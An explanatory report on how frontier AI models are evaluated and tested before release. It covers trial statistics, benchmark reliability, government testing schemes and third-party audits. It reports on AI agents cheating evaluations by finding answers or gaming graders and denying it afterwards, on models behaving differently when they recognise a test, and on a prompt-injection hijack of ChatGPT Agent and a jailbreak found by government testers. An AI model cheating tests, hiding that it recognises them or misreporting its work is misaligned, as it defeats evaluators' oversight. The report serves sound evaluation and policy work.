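- 100 tasks for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over

The Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but only as a starting point. The number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentage.

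### Checking the automated grader against people

Some tests need no judgment, such as checking whether two CVs received different ranks, which a short program can do. Deciding whether the hiring tool's summary of an applicant contains a made-up qualification does need judgment, and companies often use another language model for this. That model's judgments, like those of Petri's judges, need to be checked against people's.

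Suppose the judge flags made-up qualifications in 9% of 2,000 summaries. Two recruiters then read a random sample of 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find made-up qualifications in 24 (12%), while the judge flagged only 16 (8%). This suggests the judge's figure is about four percentage points too low, and adding those points to the original 9% gives a better estimate of 13% for the whole set. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a technique the Network mentions for combining many machine labels with a few human ones. The estimate still has a margin of error, which depends heavily on the 200 human labels.

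The recruiters should also compare their answers with each other. If they often disagree about what counts as made up, the grading instructions are too vague, and a better judge won't fix that. The Network also warns evaluators against choosing a property because software can score it easily. Counting invented job titles is easy, but a summary can mislead an employer just as badly by leaving out the applicant's best experience.

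### Debugging before the full run

Engineers should run a few tasks first, read the logs, fix any problems and repeat before they pay for the full run. The logs need to include every input and output, the judge's answers, and the exact versions of the model and the code. They also need to label the purpose of each run so that no one later mistakes a debugging run for the final test.

The service that runs the model can also cause faults. Some providers store a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, or accept only shorter inputs, and either can change its performance. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. Repeated runs may differ even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

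Other faults are in the questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, set out to write questions that people find easy. After removing the ones that too many people got wrong, they had 251 groups of questions, and they then discarded 115 of those groups because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. If a careful team lost almost half its material this way, the company should expect errors in its 1,000 pairs of CVs.

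### How many trials are enough

Suppose the company hides instructions in 200 different CVs, and the hiring tool follows them in two. The observed failure rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. If 10,000 applicants tried the trick, about 30 to 360 of them might succeed.

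These figures come from the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. The simpler textbook formula gives a range from −0.4% to 2.4%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low, so the company shouldn't use that formula for rare failures.

A tool that sometimes fails can still pass every trial in a test. If it fails 1% of the time, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is 0.99^n, which drops to 5% at 299 trials. The company therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial fails, it needs about 475 in total. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. It should set the number of trials beforehand, because a team that stops whenever the results look good will sometimes pass a bad tool.

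The same arithmetic limits the Network's three-way split. If the company had only 200 trials and kept 20% for the final score, that score would be based on 40 trials. Even if none of the 40 failed, the company could claim only that the failure rate is below about 7%.

Intervals also matter when a result is near a threshold. The frontier model took over the practice network in 41% of its attempts, and the company's third tier starts at 50%. If the company made 100 attempts, the interval runs from 32% to 51%, so the true rate could be above the threshold even before the company adds its safety margin for better tools and prompts.

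### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

All 100 of those attempts were on one practice network, so the interval estimates how often the model would take over that network and can't be applied to a hospital with different software.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is its performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included.

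Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always answers the same 80 correctly and the same 20 wrongly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80% every time the test is run. Its generalised accuracy is also about 80%, give or take roughly eight points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. A second model that answers the same 80 and four more correctly is certainly better on this benchmark, but four questions are too few to show that it is better in general.

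A clean result can be much weaker evidence when the trials repeat the same instructions. Suppose the company gets its 300 clean trials by testing 30 hidden instructions ten times each. If 5% of all the instructions applicants might write would fool the tool every time, there is still a 21% chance that none of the 30 is among them. The company would then report "below 1%" when the true figure was 5%. With 300 different instructions, the chance that none would fool the tool is practically zero.

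Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST reports that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who needs a model for new questions would have no good reason to prefer the higher-scoring model in such a pair.

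The usual way of calculating an interval treats each question's score as one observation. Keller and colleagues found that the resulting interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. They also tried a generalised linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gave similar scores with narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the data.

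The regression also showed that the models found chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond harder than physics or biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels did not predict well which questions the models would find hard. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83%, but their answers to the same question varied more from run to run on the formal logic task than on the task that uses small tables of data. On the table task, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. Consistent errors are easier to investigate, because an engineer can study the questions that a model always gets wrong.

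### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A system that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). One success may be enough to cause harm if the ability is dangerous, but people who depend on a product need it to work every time, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often repeated attempts all succeed.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this directly. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times and varying the wording, the data formats and the technical conditions. Their 12 metrics cover four subjects:

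- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when the task is the same
- robustness, or how well it copes when conditions change
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks set rules and how much harm follows

Consistency of outcomes is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task scores 0.16. An agent that always completes seven tasks out of ten and always fails the other three scores 1. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but a company could keep the second agent away from the three tasks it can't do. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

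Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The agents often coped well with real technical failures, such as a service that timed out, but had trouble when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Most couldn't predict which tasks they would fail. The Princeton team calls its findings preliminary because they rest on a small number of benchmarks.

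The team wants NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, but NIST's January draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That position makes sense when each run takes days. It is harder to defend for the hiring tool, because the company can rank the same 100 applicants five times in an afternoon and count how many move on or off the shortlist. An applicant whose interview depends on which run the employer used has a fair complaint, even if the tool's average accuracy is high.

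*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has more recent evidence. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

From those six answers, the team calculated the chance that four in a row would all be right. If a model gets five of the six right, its ordinary score on that question is 83%, but its consistency score is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible groups of four contain only right answers.

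The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions of a question (a "family") correctly four times each, they averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The best models managed 86%, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, so a company whose product reads scanned CVs has reason to test that ability most thoroughly.

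These scores can't be read as failure rates in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time. A Gemini model graded the answers. A Claude model then reviewed those marked wrong and found that about 3% of them might have been right, but this check couldn't detect wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

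### How results mislead, and how to notice

A model that has seen the test questions in training can recall the answers instead of working them out. A model contaminated in this way usually scores lower on new questions of the same difficulty. If the hiring tool treats 99% of the published CV pairs equally but only 93% of newly written ones, the company should rely on the lower figure. To limit the problem, Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of their questions.

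Weak elicitation produces the opposite error, a score that is too low. The logs may contain refusals, answers in the wrong format, or attempts that ended because the model hit a limit. Another sign is a score that keeps rising as the model gets more time or more attempts. If the model takes over the practice network in 20% of one-hour attempts and 41% of four-hour attempts, the test has not yet reached the limit of its ability. The company should extend the time limit or report that the true figure is probably higher.

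The clearest sign that a model has recognised a test is a remark in the transcript such as "this looks like an evaluation", and the Network recommends reporting how often that happens. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, so the company can run an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of the same task. A large difference in behaviour would be a warning that the model acts differently when it recognises a test, although no difference might only mean that the realistic version wasn't convincing.

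Agents can also cheat. Hamin and Edelman (2025) distinguish two main types of cheating in their report on the US testing centre's search of its old test logs. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, usually on the internet. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

Agents solved tasks by cheating in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs on two public benchmarks, and in at least 4.8% of the logs on one of the centre's own cybersecurity tests. On that test, some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. A company can learn little from such a result about the model's skill at finding weaknesses, but it shouldn't simply delete the result, because a model that can crash a hospital's server is dangerous in another way.

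These rates are too low for occasional checks to catch cheating reliably. If 0.3% of logs contain cheating, someone who reads 50 of them at random has a 14% chance of seeing a case. Hamin and Edelman therefore recommend using AI tools to search all the transcripts, with people reviewing what the tools find. They also suggest stating the rules in the task itself and closing known loopholes. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a substitute for searching the transcripts. According to CyberScoop, UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for this behaviour had tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

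Whether to give the agent internet access is often the most important decision. Without it, the agent can't look up the answers, but it also lacks a resource that real attackers and employees have. For the practice network, the company could provide an offline copy of ordinary reference material, which would keep the model reasonably well equipped without giving it access to the solution or to a real hospital.

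### What the report must contain

Most published results leave out details that a reader would need to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked them for a short list of settings needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature and the maximum answer length. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. None of the results from agent tests included the plan the agent had followed or the limits on its work.

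Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 17% of them on average. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, just over half contained scores that differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a difference comes from the model, the prompt or a mistake.

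The survey also found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. That figure probably understates how much documentation exists, because the team matched detailed descriptions to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and some of the missing information may be in places its software did not search. This limitation casts less doubt on the finding about settings, since a reader who sees only a score on a leaderboard lacks the same information.

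Reuel and colleagues built their list of what a report should include from 52 research papers, and interviewed 12 people who produce or use evaluations. Based on that list and the advice from NIST and the Network, a record for the practice network could look like this.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and decision rule | Can the model, working alone, take over the network in at least 50% of attempts? Written before the test |
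| Model and settings | Exact version, provider, temperature, reasoning effort, time limit, tools; safeguards off |
| Test and tuning | Version of the network; the prompts the team tried, and the separate tasks on which it tuned them |
| Scoring | A program checks whether the model reached the patient records; each attempt counts once |
| Result | 41 of 100 attempts; 95% interval from 32% to 51%; this network only |
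| Problems | Three attempts crashed the server and count as failures; in 12 attempts the model mentioned being in a test |
| People | Who ran the test, who read the logs, and who paid for the work |
| Claim | The model may be above the 50% threshold, so the third-tier safeguards apply |

The last row needs the most care because managers and customers will repeat it. "Our model cannot take over a hospital" would be false, and even the true statement "our model scored below the danger threshold" would be misleading.

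The company shouldn't publish everything in the record. Canada's AI safety institute, in an article that UK AISI summarises, argues for being as open as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as methods for getting past safeguards and test questions about weapons. A public version could leave out the successful attack steps and still give the settings, the number of attempts and the interval. Including these takes almost no effort, because a well-configured harness has already saved most of them.

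## Giving government testers access to a model before release

The developer produced the test record described so far. Government testers can repeat some of the tests, and some of these testers know about real attacks that no company has seen. American and British law don't require the invented company to give them access before release, but the EU's AI Office can demand access to the model.

The United States now has two routes for giving government testers access to a model before release. CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, signs agreements with developers that cover several kinds of risk. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a separate scheme, led by security agencies, that covers only hacking ability.

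### The agreements with the American centre

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with the centre, in August 2024. The agreements allowed it to test each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. MeriTalk reports that the centre later renegotiated both agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

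NIST's announcement of those three, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the best public account of what a developer hands over. Developers frequently supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because if the model refused requests, testers couldn't see what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. Evaluators from several agencies may take part, in classified facilities if necessary, and experts from across government give feedback through a task force called TRAINS. The centre can test the model again after release.

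The centre publishes very little of this testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In late 2024 it published two joint reports with its British counterpart, one on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on OpenAI's o1. The second found that o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Since then the centre's published assessments have mostly covered Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some frontier developers.

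### What the testing changed

NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but doesn't name one. The specific examples come from the developers.

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that testers at the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI had believed its other defences made these flaws harmless. An attacker who combined them with planted instructions could take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

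Anthropic published a similar account that month. American and British testers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that worked for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic redesigned part of its defences to address the underlying weakness, because similar attacks would still have worked if it had blocked only that one.

Both companies had an interest in showing that cooperation works, and neither said in its account which findings it chose not to act on. Still, the ChatGPT Agent case is good evidence that outside testers can find a serious fault that a well-funded developer looked for and missed. It also suggests that developers are more likely to act on a security flaw, which an engineer can repair in a day, than on a model's dangerous knowledge of chemistry, which has no comparable fix.

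### Access for the British institute

UK AISI's access depends on promises that leading developers made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and on arrangements the institute has since made with individual companies.

Developers can give government testers more than the model itself. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against its products helping with biological weapons. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, versions of its models that didn't refuse requests, and the reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

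A tester who sees the monitor's reasoning can work out why an attack failed and adjust the next one. Real attackers rarely see that reasoning, so an attack found this way may be harder to carry out in practice than it looks. A developer trying to fix its safeguards before launch can reasonably accept this drawback because testers will find more weaknesses.

A developer can also stop cooperating. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

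### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build the scheme, in consultation with NIST and others. Section 3 sets out how it should work:

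1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
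4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public launch. If the invented company planned to give its model to a few power companies and banks on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else in April, government testers could start on 30 January. A month is long enough to run the practice hospital network many times, but testers could easily spend most of it finding the prompts and tools that bring out the model's full ability. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme's possible gaps include a review that is too short, criteria that are too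 narrow, and major developers that decline to take part.

The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so the definition would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The centre at NIST would have to identify such a model under the older agreements, which extend to biology and chemistry.

Under Section 3(c), officials cannot use the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws.

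The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. It calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but a developer whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order itself. The developer would need those promises in a signed agreement.

### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration met its 1 August deadline. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the tests would measure models' offensive hacking abilities before wider release. The White House would discuss the framework with industry on 4 August, but the official who confirmed it gave no details of its contents (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework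 is done*).

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it appears to have stayed unpublished. In October, policy researchers were still proposing that the government publish criteria for trusted partners, and there was no sign of a public version of the framework by early December.

The secrecy favours companies that have seen the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The invented company, with $600 million in revenue, is small compared with Google or Microsoft. If it wasn't at the August meeting, it would be planning a launch around rules it hadn't seen but its larger competitors had.

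### The tests the government ran on GLM-5.2

Published assessments give a better idea of what government testing involves. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The American centre, then still called CAISI, tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes nine capability tests, with three American models for comparison: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

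| Test | Who built it | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon researchers | Turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | The centre, from exercises on an Arizona State University platform | Solve difficult hacking exercises | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (private) | The centre | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
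| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | Fix real faults in public software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| FrontierScience | OpenAI | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | New York University researchers | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Three mathematics sets | The centre, from student competitions | Solve advanced school problems | 95.5–98.6% | 97.7–100% |

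The centre built five of the nine tests itself and took the other four from universities and OpenAI. The company supplied two of the tests that compared its own model with a Chinese rival, but there is little sign that this helped OpenAI, because GPT-5.5 scored lowest of the three American models on both. The centre ran its agent tests with software from Inspect, the British government's harness.

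Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 percentage points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench, the centre's own uncontaminated private test. On PortBench, the centre also found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The gap may be wider on PortBench because GLM-5.2 saw some of the public problems in training, but it could also be wider because PortBench involves rewriting programs, while SWE-bench Verified involves repairing them.

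The centre combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing. If a model's ability is θ and a question's difficulty is δ, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The centre rescaled ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of completing a task, a model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a separate scale for hacking, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier.

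The testers also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out configuration errors in their own setup. They used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics questions, and scores fell by 5–10% without it.

Their tests of safeguards and security were smaller. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten longer tasks that asked it to build an attack without giving a reason. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. That test measured only how willingly and in how much detail a model answered, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would have looked as dangerous as one that gave correct ones.

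The centre did not need Z.ai's permission to run the tests, because it downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. For the capability tests of the American models, however, it used versions with their system-level safeguards, the filters that surround a model, switched off. Outside researchers could not repeat the comparison with the public versions, which have those filters on.

The centre's July assessment of GLM-5.2 may have been the last report of this kind it published for some time. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing them. In late November, NIST still listed the July assessment among the centre's latest news.

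### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

The executive order has the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the scheme, because no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

Suppose the classified threshold were 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and a dangerous model scored only 45% because the agency's test had a faulty time limit. The agency would tell the developer that its model was not covered. Only the agency could notice the error, because nobody outside it would have seen the time limit.

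The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, so a rural hospital or small bank could see whether it qualified.

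The proposal would help with technical errors but do less for independence from the government, since these centres depend on federal sponsors, often the same department that houses the NSA. An assessor might readily report a broken time limit but hesitate to tell its main customer that the whole threshold was wrong.

The order does require the NSA's director to consult others, including the head of the White House cyber office. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton, the administration's intelligence chief, is taking over that office for an interim period. This weakens the check on the NSA, because the official it must consult is also responsible for the intelligence agencies, including the NSA itself.

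### The centre and the White House

A similar problem may have arisen at NIST. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that White House officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. The details are uncertain because the account rests on these two sources. The centre was in a poor position to resist such a request. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre.

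A developer might give government scientists a model without its safeguards so that they can measure it. If their findings go straight to the officials who decide which companies may use the model, the findings may influence a decision that affects the developer's business. The developer might then give the testers less access, for instance by supplying only the version with safeguards.

The closer link to the White House could also help, because findings protect people only if they reach someone with the power to act. But a centre can brief the White House without reporting to it. A fixed rule on publication would help more than a change in the chain of command. If the centre had to publish a summary of every assessment within, say, 90 days of a model's release, outsiders would at least notice when one was missing.

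### Testing in America before Britain

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI yet. The administration wanted an American review to come first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

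News outlets differed on how firm the request was. Reuters wrote "asks", Koopman (2026) used the stronger "tells" in the headline *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti called the request a ban in *СМИ* (2026).

A reasonable argument for the American position is that if a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every additional organisation that holds it before the flaws are fixed adds some risk. But UK AISI had already handled unreleased American models for years, and its testers might find a problem that the Americans missed. Testing in sequence also takes time. If each government needed 30 days, the invented company would have to finish its model 60 days before the first partner received it, and it would be tempted to skip the second test.

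The request lasted a few weeks. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it, so developers could again share models with the British before release.

### The case for secrecy and for voluntary access

Secrecy has advantages in this kind of test. It keeps the questions out of training data, as with NIST's hidden test sets, and PortBench shows how useful that can be. A hacking benchmark might also contain unrepaired flaws, and publishing it would give attackers a list of them. The exact threshold is sensitive too, because a developer that knew it was 60% could keep adjusting a model until it scored 58%.

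The need to keep test items secret does not justify keeping the whole framework secret. The government could still publish who qualifies as a trusted partner, how long a review takes, what happens to a developer's data and how to challenge a designation, just as an exam board withholds its questions but publishes the syllabus and the rules for appeals.

There is also a good argument for voluntary access. The administration set up its scheme in 60 days, while bills that would require testing are still waiting in Congress. Developers may be more open with a tester who cannot punish them, and handing over a model without safeguards takes unusual openness. Most of the leading American developers have signed up without any law requiring it.

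Because testing is voluntary, companies can stay out. In June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to join the others, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). A reckless developer would most need testing but be the least likely to volunteer.

### How voluntary it is in practice

Officials have already done more than invite companies to take part, most clearly in mid-June, within two weeks of the order. The Congressional Research Service describes the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier AI model" with advanced hacking abilities. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports instead that the government restricted two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and that Anthropic then suspended Fable 5.

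An order to suspend a product is more drastic than a limit on who may use it, but the two accounts may describe the same events, since a company that can't check every customer's citizenship may have to shut everyone out. A limit based on citizenship resembles American export controls, which can treat showing sensitive technology to a foreigner as an export. If officials relied on that kind of power, the clause against licensing would not have stopped them.

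A month later, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

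The law firm Ropes & Gray had predicted in June that taking part in the scheme could become an expectation. Once most large developers take part, a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation, and the practice can become the standard of care by which others judge it.

For developers whose models are weak at hacking, giving access is probably as voluntary as the order describes. Refusing looks risky for the few developers with the strongest models, because the government has shown that it can restrict a product within days of launch. For them, access is close to a requirement, but without the protections that usually come with one. A statute would define who is covered, set a deadline for the decision and let a company appeal. Companies now can't read the criteria and can't easily tell a request from an order.

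The British arrangement is closer to voluntary. UK AISI could not stop Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5.1 untested, and it had no way to make up for the missing test before customers started using the model.

### What the invented company should agree to

The company should offer its frontier model to both governments. The testers may find a flaw such as the one in ChatGPT Agent, and they have weapons expertise that the company would struggle to hire. The company doesn't need to offer its hiring tool, because neither government's scheme covers fairness to job applicants.

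Before it hands anything over, it should settle these points in writing:

- **The version.** Testers need the model with its safeguards off to measure ability, and the release version to measure the safeguards. The agreement should provide for both.
- **The place.** The company can let testers use the model on its own servers, which keeps the model's weights in one place. Classified tests may require a copy inside a government facility. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding such material could become a target for attackers.
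- **The readers.** The agreement should name the agencies that receive the results and limit what they may use them for.
- **The feedback.** Testers should report serious flaws at once and provide enough detail for engineers to reproduce them, even if the full report stays classified.
- **The timetable.** A fixed end date prevents a voluntary review from turning into an open-ended delay.
- **Publication.** The company should ask for a public summary that covers the tests, the model version and the main results, including unflattering ones.

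It should also ask the government early whether its model counts as a covered frontier model, because with a 41% success rate against the practice network, it can't safely assume the answer is no. If it asks in December, it can still move a March launch, but by February it may already have to take the 30 days out of its schedule.

Both governments should be able to test in the same month now that Washington has withdrawn its objection. The company should also get this confirmed in writing, because the policy changed twice in the autumn of 2026.

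## Having company tests checked by independent evaluators and auditors

Government testers focus on hacking and weapons and publish little of what they find. A customer or regulator who wants an outsider's view of the invented company's tests will usually have to rely on a third-party evaluator, an organisation other than the developer or a government that tests or audits a model. Illinois will require the company to hire one every year from 2028. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to use one before releasing a model, with two exemptions.

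### Three kinds of outside check

"Independently verified" in a brochure could refer to any of three jobs. The test in which the frontier model took over a practice hospital network in 41 of 100 attempts shows how the jobs differ.

| Job | What the outsider does | Evidence the outsider needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | Runs another 100 attempts on the same network | The exact model version, the network, the harness, the settings and the original logs | The network may be nothing like a real hospital's |
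| Run a new test | Builds a different network or tries other kinds of attack | The model without its safeguards, enough time and computing power, and details of how customers will use it | The evaluator may not bring out the model's full ability |
| Audit the company | Checks whether the company did what its safety framework promised | The unredacted framework, dated test records, records of the release decision, and interviews with staff | The framework may promise too little |

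If the repeated test produces 47 successes, chance could easily explain the difference from 41, but 62 successes would be a reason to look for a mistake or a change in the settings.

A repeated test has the same design faults as the original. A new test is therefore usually better evidence of danger, but it takes more skill. OpenAI's advice on third-party evaluations says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, whereas current models use tools and track information over many steps. An evaluator who only asked a model questions about hacking would learn little about what it could do to a network.

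An auditor would start from the company's own rules. Those rules put the model in the third tier, so the auditor would check that the third-tier safeguards were in place at launch and that nobody had changed the threshold after seeing the result. A rival company that had set its threshold at 80% could pass the same audit with weaker safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, gives three reasons for using outside assessors: to confirm a developer's claims, to add an independent method and to supply missing expertise. Those reasons mostly concern the first two jobs, while Illinois has made the third job compulsory.

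### The yearly audit in Illinois

Under SB 315, a large frontier developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The invented company already qualifies, so the first date applies. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April.

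The Illinois law requires an audit of compliance with one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal use and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the audit need not cover it. Summaries of the law differ on what the auditor checks, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives a broader description than the text, of audits "examining model risks and mitigations".

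*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the requirement relatively modest because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework and does not evaluate the model's abilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. It adds that the audits will serve their purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks.

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. But auditors do not need a licence, and the developer chooses its own auditor and can keep the same one for years.

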